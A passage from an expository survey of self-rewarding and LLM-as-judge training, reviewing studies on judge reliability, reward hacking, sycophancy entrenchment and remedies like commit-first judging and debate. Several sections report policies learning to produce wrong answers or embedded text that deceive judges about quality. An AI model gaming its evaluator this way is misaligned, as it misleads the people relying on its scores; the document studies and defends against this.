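Training a model on its selected answers changes how it writes, so the old pairs no longer resemble its output. A developer can then have the new model write and judge a fresh batch of candidates, and train it again. Each round starts from better data than the last if the model's judging improves along with its writing. Otherwise, the model trains on its earlier mistakes and repeats them when it judges the next batch.

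### Self-rewarding models

Yuan and colleagues tried this loop on Llama 2 70B in January 2024. They first produced a model called M1 by fine-tuning the base model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,775 examples of judging. A model fine-tuned only on the human answers wrote the judgements, and the researchers kept those that matched human rankings. M1 then scored four of its own answers to each new prompt, and DPO on 3,964 pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers produced M2. M2 made 6,942 pairs in the same way, which were used to train M3. The paper counts three iterations, but the first is ordinary fine-tuning, so only two rounds of DPO used self-selected targets.

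The judging prompt has the model score a response by adding points, up to five, for relevance, coverage of the question, usefulness, clarity and expert quality. Before any training on judging examples, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but on only 26.6% with an older prompt that described the five scores as separate categories.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
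| AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| Average answer length, relative to M1 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 2.34 |
| Agreement with people on pairs of answers (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |

The win rate doubled, but the answers more than doubled in length, and these win rates are not corrected for length. The later length-controlled benchmark showed that asking GPT-4 Turbo for detailed rather than brief answers can move its win rate by 40 points, so the table cannot show how much the writing improved.

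The evidence on judging is also thin. Training on the judging examples raised agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, while the two self-rewarding rounds added only three points, which could be chance with 531 test examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model which follows instructions better also judges better, since judging is itself an instruction-following task. But the test used human-written answers, whereas in the loop the model judges its own. The loop also relied on an outside model, Claude 2, to compare successive checkpoints and decide when training should stop.

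### Training the judge as well

In Yuan and colleagues' method, the self-selected pairs train the model only to write answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, from July 2024, adds pairs that train it to judge them. For each prompt, the method takes the answer whose eleven scores vary most. The same model, acting as a *meta-judge*, then compares the written judgements of that answer two at a time, in both orders. The judgements with the highest and lowest Elo ratings become the chosen and rejected examples in a preference pair.

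Four rounds of training on 5,000 prompts each raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 22.9% to 39.4%. A version without judge training, which used the same rule favouring shorter answers, reached 35.5%. On Arena-Hard, the version with judge training scored 29.1% and the version without it scored 27.3%. Each Arena-Hard score has a margin of error of about two points, so that lead may be due to chance.

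As a test of judging, each model picked its favourite and least favourite of seven answers by the original Llama model, and GPT-4 compared the two. GPT-4 agreed with the original model's choices 55.8% of the time, counting ties as half. After two rounds of training, agreement was 61.6% with judge training and 54.9% without it. After four rounds, it was about 64.5% for both versions. Judge training left no visible advantage in judging at the end, so it may have helped by providing better training pairs early on.

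On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had labelled consistently in both orders, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 only 57.4% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original model. Yuan and colleagues' 81.7% came from a much larger model and human-written answers. The loop depends on pairs of answers from one policy, which are harder to tell apart.

Judge training also changed the scores. The meta-judge preferred the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. When the two scores were equal, the share of cases in which it chose the judgement shown first rose from 48% to 88%. Both judgements concern the same answer, so a near-automatic preference for the higher score cannot reflect the answer's quality and only teaches the judge to give higher scores.

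After two rounds, the judge's average score for a fixed set of answers had risen from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5. Because the scale stops at 5, good and mediocre answers bunch together near the top, which makes them harder to rank than if every score had risen by the same amount. The judge partly offset this by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the prompt asked for whole numbers. The last two rounds trained only the writing.

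### Why progress slows

As the policy improves, even an accurate judge has fewer useful comparisons to make. If the policy in the train example learns to write candidate B almost every time, its best and worst answers may both be versions of B that differ slightly in wording.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trace the effect through the gradient of the DPO loss:

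$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, so the factor $1-\sigma(\hat r)$ always lies between 0 and 1. The bracket sets the direction of the update. It is the change that would make the chosen answer more probable minus the change that would do the same for the rejected one. For two identical answers, these cancel exactly. For similar answers, Wang and colleagues prove that

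$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\| \le C\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the two answers and $C$ is a finite number that depends on the pair. As long as $C$ does not grow, the update must shrink as the representations converge.

In ordinary self-rewarding with Llama-3.1-8B, the representations did become more similar over four rounds, and the gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold. This causes a second problem, because close pairs are easier to mislabel. In the earlier calculation, two random candidates differed in quality about as much as the judge erred, and 75% of labels were right. If the spread in quality shrinks to a ninth and the errors stay the same size, only about 54% are right. A larger learning rate could offset small gradients,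 but it would also amplify the effect of wrong labels.

Wang and colleagues' remedy takes the two sides of each pair from different stages of training. Each round has four steps:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers, and the current model scores them all.
2. The current model's best answer is the chosen one. The initial model's worst answer is the rejected one, unless the current model's worst scores as low or lower.
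3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the best of them outscores the chosen answer, it takes its place.
4. The current model trains on the updated pairs, and its temporary successor is discarded.

In the train example, the initial model could still supply candidate D, which has a wrong answer and shows no working, long after the policy had stopped writing anything like it.

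The table shows AlpacaEval win rates from the best round of each method, with GPT-4o as grader.

| Model | Self-rewarding | Temporal version | Self-rewarding, length-controlled | Temporal version, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.4 | 8.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 29.4 | 19.9 | 27.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32.9 | 33.7 | 35.6 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1 | 35.9 | 21.5 | 34.0 |
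| Mistral-7B | 27.6 | 35.2 | 25.5 | 30.6 |

The gains are large for the three mid-sized models and modest for the 70B model. The 3B model's gain disappears after length correction. The temporal version ran for two rounds and ordinary self-rewarding for four, so that both used the same number of DPO runs. This comparison does not account for the extra answers that the temporal version has to sample and score.

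Most of the benefit came from using the initial model's answers as the rejected ones. Without the future model, Llama-3.1-8B still reached 29.1% after four rounds, or 25.7% with length control. Always rejecting the initial model's answers may teach the policy to abandon its original style, whether or not that style was a fault. The 8B model's answers grew from 1,324 to 2,063 characters, compared with 1,882 for ordinary self-rewarding.

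More contrast does not improve the judge. Both methods improved substantially when a separate judge, AutoJ-13B, replaced the self-judge. The smaller AutoJ-6B performed about as well as the self-judge.

### A frozen or an updated judge

The methods above keep the judge fixed while they build each round's pairs, then replace it with the newly trained model. In the SELF-JUDGE comparison mentioned earlier, Lee and colleagues also tried a judge that changes continuously. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 20.26% to 44.88% with the frozen judge and to 42.38% with the changing one. The MT-Bench scores were 4.80 and 4.67 out of 10, respectively.

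The difference on AlpacaEval is about 20 of 805 prompts and comes from one run of each kind, so it is weak evidence for freezing the judge. The results do show that training with an updated judge can produce about 90% of the gain, at least over a single stage.

Both choices have risks. A frozen judge has fixed blind spots, so the policy can learn over the whole run to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts. An updated judge changes along with the policy, and training on pairs that teach writing does nothing to keep its verdicts accurate. Lee and colleagues also repeated the whole stage three times, with a new frozen judge each time. The policy kept improving, though by less in each round. After the third round, using the policy's own verdicts to pick the best of 16 answers still helped, so the policy had not lost its ability to judge.

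### The self-confirming loop

An updated self-judge can repeat the policy's most confident mistakes. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, separate three properties of a self-generated reward that usually change together. For $G$ answers to a prompt, let $r_i$ be the reward that answer $i$ receives, $r_i^\star$ the reward it deserves, and $\tilde r_i$ the reward that the policy alone would give it. Then

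$$\text{noise} = \frac1G\sum_i |r_i - r_i^\star|, \qquad \text{coupling} = 1 - \frac1G\sum_i |r_i - \tilde r_i|$$

The third property is the balance between *under-reward*, the total by which rewards are too low, and *over-reward*, the total by which they are too high. Tan and colleagues divide under-reward by over-reward and subtract the ratio expected if errors were equally common for right and wrong answers. A negative result means the errors tend towards over-reward.

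Suppose the policy answers the train question eight times, and five answers make C's mistake while three are right. If the most common answer counts as correct, all eight rewards are wrong, so the noise is 1. If each answer's reward is the share of the eight answers that agree with it, the mistaken ones get 0.625, the right ones get 0.375, and the noise is 0.625. Coupling is 1 in both cases, because the rewards come entirely from the policy. If the five had been right instead, the majority vote would have made no errors.

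Tan and colleagues studied each property separately by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic, where they knew every correct reward and could add errors deliberately. More noise slowed learning, lowered final accuracy and eventually made training collapse. Stronger coupling helped when the policy's most common answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. Final accuracy also fell when they held the noise constant but shifted the errors towards over-reward.

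Under-reward mainly weakens the push towards right answers, while over-reward also pushes towards wrong ones. If the judge wrongly rejects B, the GRPO advantages for candidates A to D are +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. B loses 0.58, but A, which has the same final answer, gains three times as much, and neither wrong answer gains. If the judge wrongly accepts C, as in the earlier example, C gains 0.58, and no other candidate with the same mistake has a negative advantage to offset this.

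Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with several kinds of reward. The table shows averages over six benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | Single attempts that are right (%) | Problems with a right answer in eight attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| The policy's own verdicts | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Agreement with the most common answer | 33.0 | 47.1 |
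| Share of answers that agree | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Two policies combined | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Answer key | 38.9 | 55.5 |

The model's accuracy roughly halved when it was trained on its own verdicts. Overall, the verdicts were less coupled to the policy than majority votes were, but they could still be strongly coupled to it on wrong answers, where coupling does the most harm. This result comes from a single model specialised in mathematics, which may be an unusually poor judge. Training on majority votes improved accuracy on single attempts but reduced the number of problems the model could solve in eight tries, so the policy had become narrower.

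As a remedy, Tan and colleagues propose a combined reward that pools answers from two policies trained on different parts of the data. When the two policies agree confidently, answers that match the consensus get nearly full reward. When they disagree, less common answers still get some reward, and the method trains on fewer copies of the most common answer. After training, the developer merges the two sets of weights into one model. In their tests, removing the second policy hurt performance the most. The method needs final answers that a program can match, so it does not extend directly to essays or advice.

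### What the convergence theory proves

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer mathematical guarantees for repeated self-rewarding. They define the reward as the model's own log probability for the answer:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

The model therefore earns more for answers it already finds likely. Fu and colleagues summarise its initial uncertainty by a *condition number*,

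$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^\star \mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_0^\star$ is the model's most probable answer to prompt $x$. If that answer always has a probability of 0.1, $\kappa_0$ is 10.

They first show that one round can be too little. With $n$ training examples and $|\Pi|$ possible models, there are hard cases where the trained model still gives its top answer a probability of one half or less on a share of prompts of at least about $\sqrt{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|/n}$. For $T$ rounds, they prove an upper bound:

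$$F_T \lesssim \frac{S + I_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt n}, \qquad S = c^{-1/2}, \qquad I_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $F_T$ is the chance that the final model gives its top answer a probability of at most $1-\delta$. On the right, $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log probability between a top answer and the runner-up, and $c$ is the smallest probability of a top answer across all prompts and rounds. The sign $\lesssim$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The term $S$ does not depend on the number of rounds, while $I_T$, which depends on the initial model, shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor initial model.

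This conclusion is weaker than it looks because extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The definition of $c$ includes the initial model, so $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$, and the term that shrinks is never larger than the term that remains. If the initial model is very unsure about even one prompt, $c$ stays small however many rounds follow.

The larger limitation is that the theorem does not involve correctness. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer of 2 hours 45 minutes with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4, each in a single fixed wording. If the penalty for moving away from the current model has a weight of 1, the ideal update squares both probabilities and rescales them. The wrong answer rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three, which counts as success under the theorem. Fu and colleagues describe the process as a safeguard against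 a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but the proof supports this only if the flaw is a lack of confidence.

The theory applies to methods that reward confidence directly, but it explains a written verdict only to the extent that the judge favors probable text. Yuan and colleagues' judge reads an answer, gives reasons and awards points, so it can score a rare correct answer above a common wrong one, which a log-probability reward cannot do. It can also reward length or polish independently of probability. A guarantee for written verdicts would have to include the judge's accuracy on answers to the same prompt and how that accuracy changes from round to round.

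### Can self-training entrench misbehaviour?

A model that starts with a bad habit may reinforce it by training on its own output. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute with 108 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, which they had deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave in one of four ways:

- *Reward hacking*: exploiting flaws in how a task is graded.
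- *Emergent misalignment*: giving broadly harmful answers after training on risky financial advice.
- *Spurious correlation*: rating restaurant reviews as positive because they mention ambiance.
- *Sycophancy*: confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.

They then trained each model further with one of seven methods that make a model agree with itself, in more than 600 runs altogether. Five methods fine-tune the model on answers it has generated, sometimes after refining or filtering them. The other two train the model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would without the cue, by matching either its outputs or its internal activations. A control run fine-tuned the model on one answer per prompt, generated by always taking the most probable next token, with no scoring or selection.

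For each behaviour, the table shows how often it became less common across the seven methods, and the average percentage-point change in its rate for the control and the two cue-based methods.

| Behaviour | Runs in which it became less common | Control | Matching outputs | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −7.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −0.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
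| Spurious correlation | 50% | – | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | −0.7 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Self-training mostly reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy. Africa and Mani suggest that a behavior survives self-training if it is consistent. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and confirmation, while the reward-hacking answers varied widely. When an 8B and a 70B model wrote training answers to the same prompts, the answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

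One of the seven methods, called self-rewarding, raised sycophancy by 6.0 points on average. The model writes a single answer to each prompt, scores it from 0 to 5 and trains on the answer with the score placed in front. Unlike Yuan and colleagues' method, this involves no selection and no losing answer, so the increase cannot come from a judge picking the most sycophantic candidate. Training the model to attach scores to its sycophantic answers may have reinforced them. Sampling the answers at random, which the control did not do, could also have contributed.

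For methods that do select, Africa and Mani prove that picking the top scorer makes misbehaviour more common if higher-scoring candidates are more likely to misbehave, and that more candidates make the effect stronger. Selection reduces misbehaviour if the reverse is true. A developer can check this before training by sorting candidates by score and measuring how often each group misbehaves. In most of their tests, score and misbehaviour were only weakly related. In one example with a 70B model, the rate of reward hacking stayed between 47% and 56% across ten score groups. They conclude that changes in the overall mix of training answers mattered more than the choice among candidates.

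The risk also depended on earlier training. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models but hardly changed (−0.2 points) in instruction-tuned ones. All the models had artificial faults and went through only one round of self-training, so the experiment does not show whether the effects would grow over several rounds or appear in ordinary models.

Self-training also increased compliance with harmful requests, which the four targeted tests did not measure. On StrongREJECT, which scores this compliance from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs. Africa and Mani therefore recommend testing a model's safety again after self-training, even if it passed before.

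## When the model learns to persuade its judge

If wrong answers that look right are easier to produce than right ones, training can raise a judge's approval while accuracy stays the same. This is a form of reward hacking, and it doesn't require intent to deceive.

### Approval without accuracy

In July 2026, Zhou tested how far a model's approval of its own answers can diverge from their accuracy when it trains on its own verdicts. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions and judged them without a reference. Zhou then used DPO to train it on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The loop ran twice, with new questions each time. Zhou suppressed the policy's reasoning so that the policy would make many mistakes on an easy task.

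A held-out check compared each final answer with the correct one on 1,319 test questions. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8% over three runs, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In longer runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy hardly moved.

When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the correct answer instead of the judge's approval, acceptance stayed level and accuracy rose by three points, so DPO alone does not explain the inflation. Zhou also had the original, untrained judge score the answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%. The judge was the same both times, so the wrong answers had become more convincing.

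With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same in all five.

Using a separate judge does not prevent the problem. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 policies against frozen judges, testing 12 combinations of policy and judge. Average accuracy on 200 held-out questions never rose by more than four points, but the judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy held steady.

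One accepted answer contained an ordinary addition error. Asked for the total number of pictures that three children drew, the policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored the answer 0.82 out of 1.

As a control, Wang rewarded correct answers instead. The larger policy's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge had caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy made no clear progress with either reward, so its flat accuracy is weaker evidence about the judge.

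### Why the gap depends on the policy's mistakes

The gap between acceptance and accuracy follows from the judge's two error rates. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy and FNR the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The judge's acceptance rate is

$$p = a\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-a)\,\text{FPR}$$

Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives

$$p - a = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR} \le 1-a$$

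The gap grows with each wrong answer the judge accepts and shrinks with each right answer it rejects. It is largest when the judge accepts every answer, and then equals the share of wrong answers.

Before training, Zhou's judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of right ones. Since 20.9% of the answers were right, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true accuracy by 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 51 points. After training, this gap averaged 73.5 points. The judge's initial leniency accounted for about two-thirds of that, and training added the rest.

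| Policy and task | Accuracy before training (%) | Ceiling on the gap (points) | Gap after training (points) | Wrong answers accepted after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9 | 79.1 | 73.5 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0 | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, step-by-step reasoning | 83.6 | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3 | 10.7 | −4.1 | – |

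With step-by-step reasoning, the policy made few mistakes, so the gap between the judge's approval rate and the true accuracy had to be small. The judge still accepted more than half of those mistakes, so a small gap does not show that the judge can recognise a wrong answer.

The effect on the training data is still very different. With reasoning suppressed, about 79% of the answers the judge accepted after training were wrong, compared with about 10% with step-by-step reasoning.

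The ceiling follows from the definitions, because a judge cannot accept more than 100% of answers, though Zhou calls it a falsifiable bound. Zhou calculates the bound from the starting accuracy, so it could fail only if accuracy fell during training. In the experiments, how close the gap came to the ceiling depended on the judge. A Llama-3.1-8B self-judge accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers before training, and its gap grew less than Qwen's. Zhou estimates the risk in advance with the first term of the formula, the starting false-positive rate multiplied by the share of wrong answers.

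### Why a panel of judges does not solve it

If a policy had learned only one judge's quirks, other judges would reject its mistakes. Zhou had several models score Qwen3-4B's answers from before and after training, without retraining. The table shows results from one run.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before (%) | Wrong answers accepted after (%) | *J* before | *J* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
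| Qwen3-4B, the policy itself | 65.1 | 90.6 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 43.8 | 55.2 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

After training, the three-family panel still accepted 55% of wrong answers in the run with the lowest figure, hardly fewer than Llama accepted alone. The average over three runs was 65%.

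Shared mistakes are part of the reason. Suppose each judge's chance of accepting a wrong answer, $q_i(s)$, rises with how plausible the answer looks, $s$, and that the judges' remaining errors are independent. Then

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{panel}} = \mathbb{E}_s[q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\,q_3(s)] \ge \text{FPR}_1 \times \text{FPR}_2 \times \text{FPR}_3$$

For example, suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible and pass each judge 90% of the time, while the other half pass each judge 10% of the time. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. If three judges' errors were unrelated, all three would accept only 12.5% of wrong answers, but here all three accept 36.5%. Training raises that rate because the model learns to produce more of the plausible wrong answers. Majority voting has the same weakness, because it can't reject an answer that every judge accepts.

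In Zhou's experiment, however, the panel failed mostly because each judge was too lenient, rather than because the judges shared mistakes. Even if their errors had been independent, three judges with these false-positive rates would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers.

Making the panel's verdict the training reward did not help either. The panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, and the rate for Qwen3-14B, which took no part in training, rose from 56% to 85%. Larger panels may also add less information than their number of judges would imply. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

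Wang found much weaker transfer between judges. A Llama judge accepted wrong answers from policies trained against the smallest Qwen judge hardly more often than it accepted those policies' earlier mistakes. Mistakes learned against larger Qwen judges fooled it somewhat more often. A policy trained against a weak judge may exploit faults peculiar to that judge, so a second judge could still catch its wrong answers.

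### Making the judge answer first

Telling a judge to check more carefully may not change what it does. Zhou instructed Qwen3-4B to solve each problem itself before scoring the candidate, and to reject the candidate if uncertain. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers from the trained policy.

Zhou then required the judge to write its own final answer before comparing, and accepted the candidate only if the two matched. The candidate remained visible throughout. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, and the judge's own answer was right 97% of the time. The sample had only 128 questions, but the drop is far too large to be chance. A Llama-3.1-8B judge also improved, with *J* rising from 0.08 to 0.91.

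This *commit-first* method works like the self-written references described earlier, so a wrong candidate should pass only if the judge makes the same mistake. If the judge's answer does not depend on the candidate, and $s$ is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the policy gets wrong, then

$$\text{FPR} \le 1-s$$

Zhou's judge solved about 93% of the problems on its own, which gives a limit of 7%. The first prompt's 71.9% is far above this, so the judge cannot have been solving the problems independently, even though the prompt included that instruction. It must have been influenced by the answer it was judging. A developer can run the same test on any judge whose own accuracy is known.

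Hiding the candidate answer from the judge guarantees independence more directly. Across the full test set, this *blind-solve* version accepted 97% of right answers and about 1% of wrong ones. When Zhou used its verdicts as the training reward, it accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers over three runs, so there was no inflation, but accuracy did not improve either.

The conditions were unusually favourable to this remedy because the judge, unlike the policy, could reason before answering and so could solve nearly all the problems. In ordinary self-judging, the judge and the policy have much the same ability, and the limit $1-s$ is least helpful on the questions where the policy most needs correction. The method also needs answers that a program can compare.

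Warnings and extra reasoning do not reliably stop other information in the prompt from influencing a judge either. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined how earlier scores influence a judge's verdict. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced this influence, though the study tried them on only one combination of model and task.

### Best-of-16 selection in code

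A judge's approval can diverge from accuracy even when the policy hasn't trained on the judge's verdicts. For each of 120 programming problems, Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs and pick one by its own judgement. Unit tests served as the held-out check.

With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. When the judge chose from 16 programs, the gap was 58.8 points (95% interval 50.6 to 66.9). Choosing this way would raise approval with any judge because of the winner's curse, but a useful judge should also have raised quality, and the share of programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

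This is surprising because the same judge had a *J* of about 0.44 over all programs. Presumably it was better at telling easy problems from hard ones than at telling good programs from bad ones for the same problem, as in Landesberg's experiment with chat answers.

The choice of prompt could affect the judge's verdicts more than the programs did. When Llama-3.1-8B judged the same set with strict instructions, its approval rate for the selected programs was 10.6 points below their true pass rate. With lenient instructions, it was 72.2 points above.

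Zhou also used these programs to test the commit-first method on harder problems. Each judge outlined its own solution before judging. The table shows the gap in points when each judge chose from 16 programs.

| Judge | Ordinary judging | Commit-first | Commit-first with a complete program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 30.8 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 22.7 | 23.1 |
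| Qwen3-14B | – | 22.5 | 19.7 |

Comparing programs with its own solutions made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of those solutions were wrong. The larger judges did better with this method, but a gap of about 20 points remained. Two correct programs can look completely different, so the judge could not rely on an exact match as it did in mathematics.

### Adding a critic

A judge too weak to solve a problem may still be able to follow someone else's criticism of a solution. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. When the judge graded alone, the reward kept rising after accuracy started to fall. The policy's answers increasingly contained text aimed at influencing the judge instead of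 solving the problem.

In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The judge read the solution and the critique and voted eight times. The solution's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training with an answer key. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they would not know when to stop training the version without the critic.

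The critic could exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues capped them at between 50 and 150 words. When they instead dropped the critic and showed the judge two solutions side by side, the policy learned to exploit this format faster than ordinary scoring, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

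### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge can also spend more computation on its own reasoning. In March 2026, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* compared judges that write out their reasoning with judges that give a score immediately. The study used scores from the much larger gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained Qwen3 judges on them. These judges supplied the reward for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters on general instructions.

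Every judge that scored without reasoning first eventually failed. The policies earned nearly the maximum reward from these judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the original policy did not prevent it either. With judges that reasoned before scoring, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising.

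| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b before policy training | Result of policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Reward rose, quality score fell |
| 14B, immediate score with written criteria | 89.7 | Reward rose, quality score fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | Reward rose, quality score fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Both rose |

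A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b poorly predicted what would happen in training. The policy learned to exploit the judge with written criteria, even though that judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more often than the successful reasoning judge did. The successful judge had learned from examples of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per verdict. Judges trained on shorter reasoning produced weaker policies.

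But the rising quality scores were misleading. When the researchers read the answers of a Llama-3.1-8B policy, they found that it had learned to write answers that failed to do what users had asked but included text that deceived the judges about their quality. Even with instructions rewritten to guard against this, gpt-oss-120b still gave these answers high scores.

The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. A reasoning judge may therefore have reproduced the preferences of gpt-oss-120b so closely that the policy learned to exploit its weaknesses as well. The other two policies scored lower on Arena-Hard, so the most effective deception may depend on the starting model.

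Better judging also cannot make up for criteria that describe quality poorly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), stronger judges greatly reduced the number of unmet criteria that a policy received credit for. But when the criteria left out important faults, judges using the criteria preferred the trained policy, while judges without them preferred the original model.

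### Which biases a policy finds first

A real judge has many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one bias at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B with scores from a larger Qwen judge and added a bonus whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a blessing, self-praise and a particular layout. They tracked the bonus separately from the ordinary score, which showed when the policy began to exploit the planted bias.

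The policy exploited the bias in six of eight combinations of feature and task, starting between steps 68 and 478. It did not learn to use blessings when following general instructions or the layout when answering health questions, perhaps because it rarely produced these features by chance.

The timing seemed to depend on how often the feature initially appeared in successful answers. The table shows this as an odds ratio, calculated from the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

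| Task and planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| Health, blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health, particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions, particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions, layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

If a feature often appears in good answers, ordinary rewards make it more common before the bonus has had much effect. Six runs are too few to establish this pattern firmly, but they suggest that the biases most closely linked to real quality are the most urgent to remove. Length is an obvious candidate, because better answers are often longer.

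Once the policy finds a bias, how quickly it spreads may depend on how hard the feature is to produce. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the chosen words every time but the layout only 66% of the time. The layout also spread more slowly in training, even when Wang and colleagues increased the bonus.

Exploiting the bias made the policy worse at its task. On a separate test of instruction-following, the score rose from 31.7 to 33.3 after training without a planted bias but fell to 23.7 after training with a bonus for self-praise. The damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, where the self-praising policy scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 before training.

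Reading the training records may provide an earlier warning. An AI agent that compared answers from different stages of training detected the exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of when the exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed it in three of the runs.

### What a policy inherits from its judge

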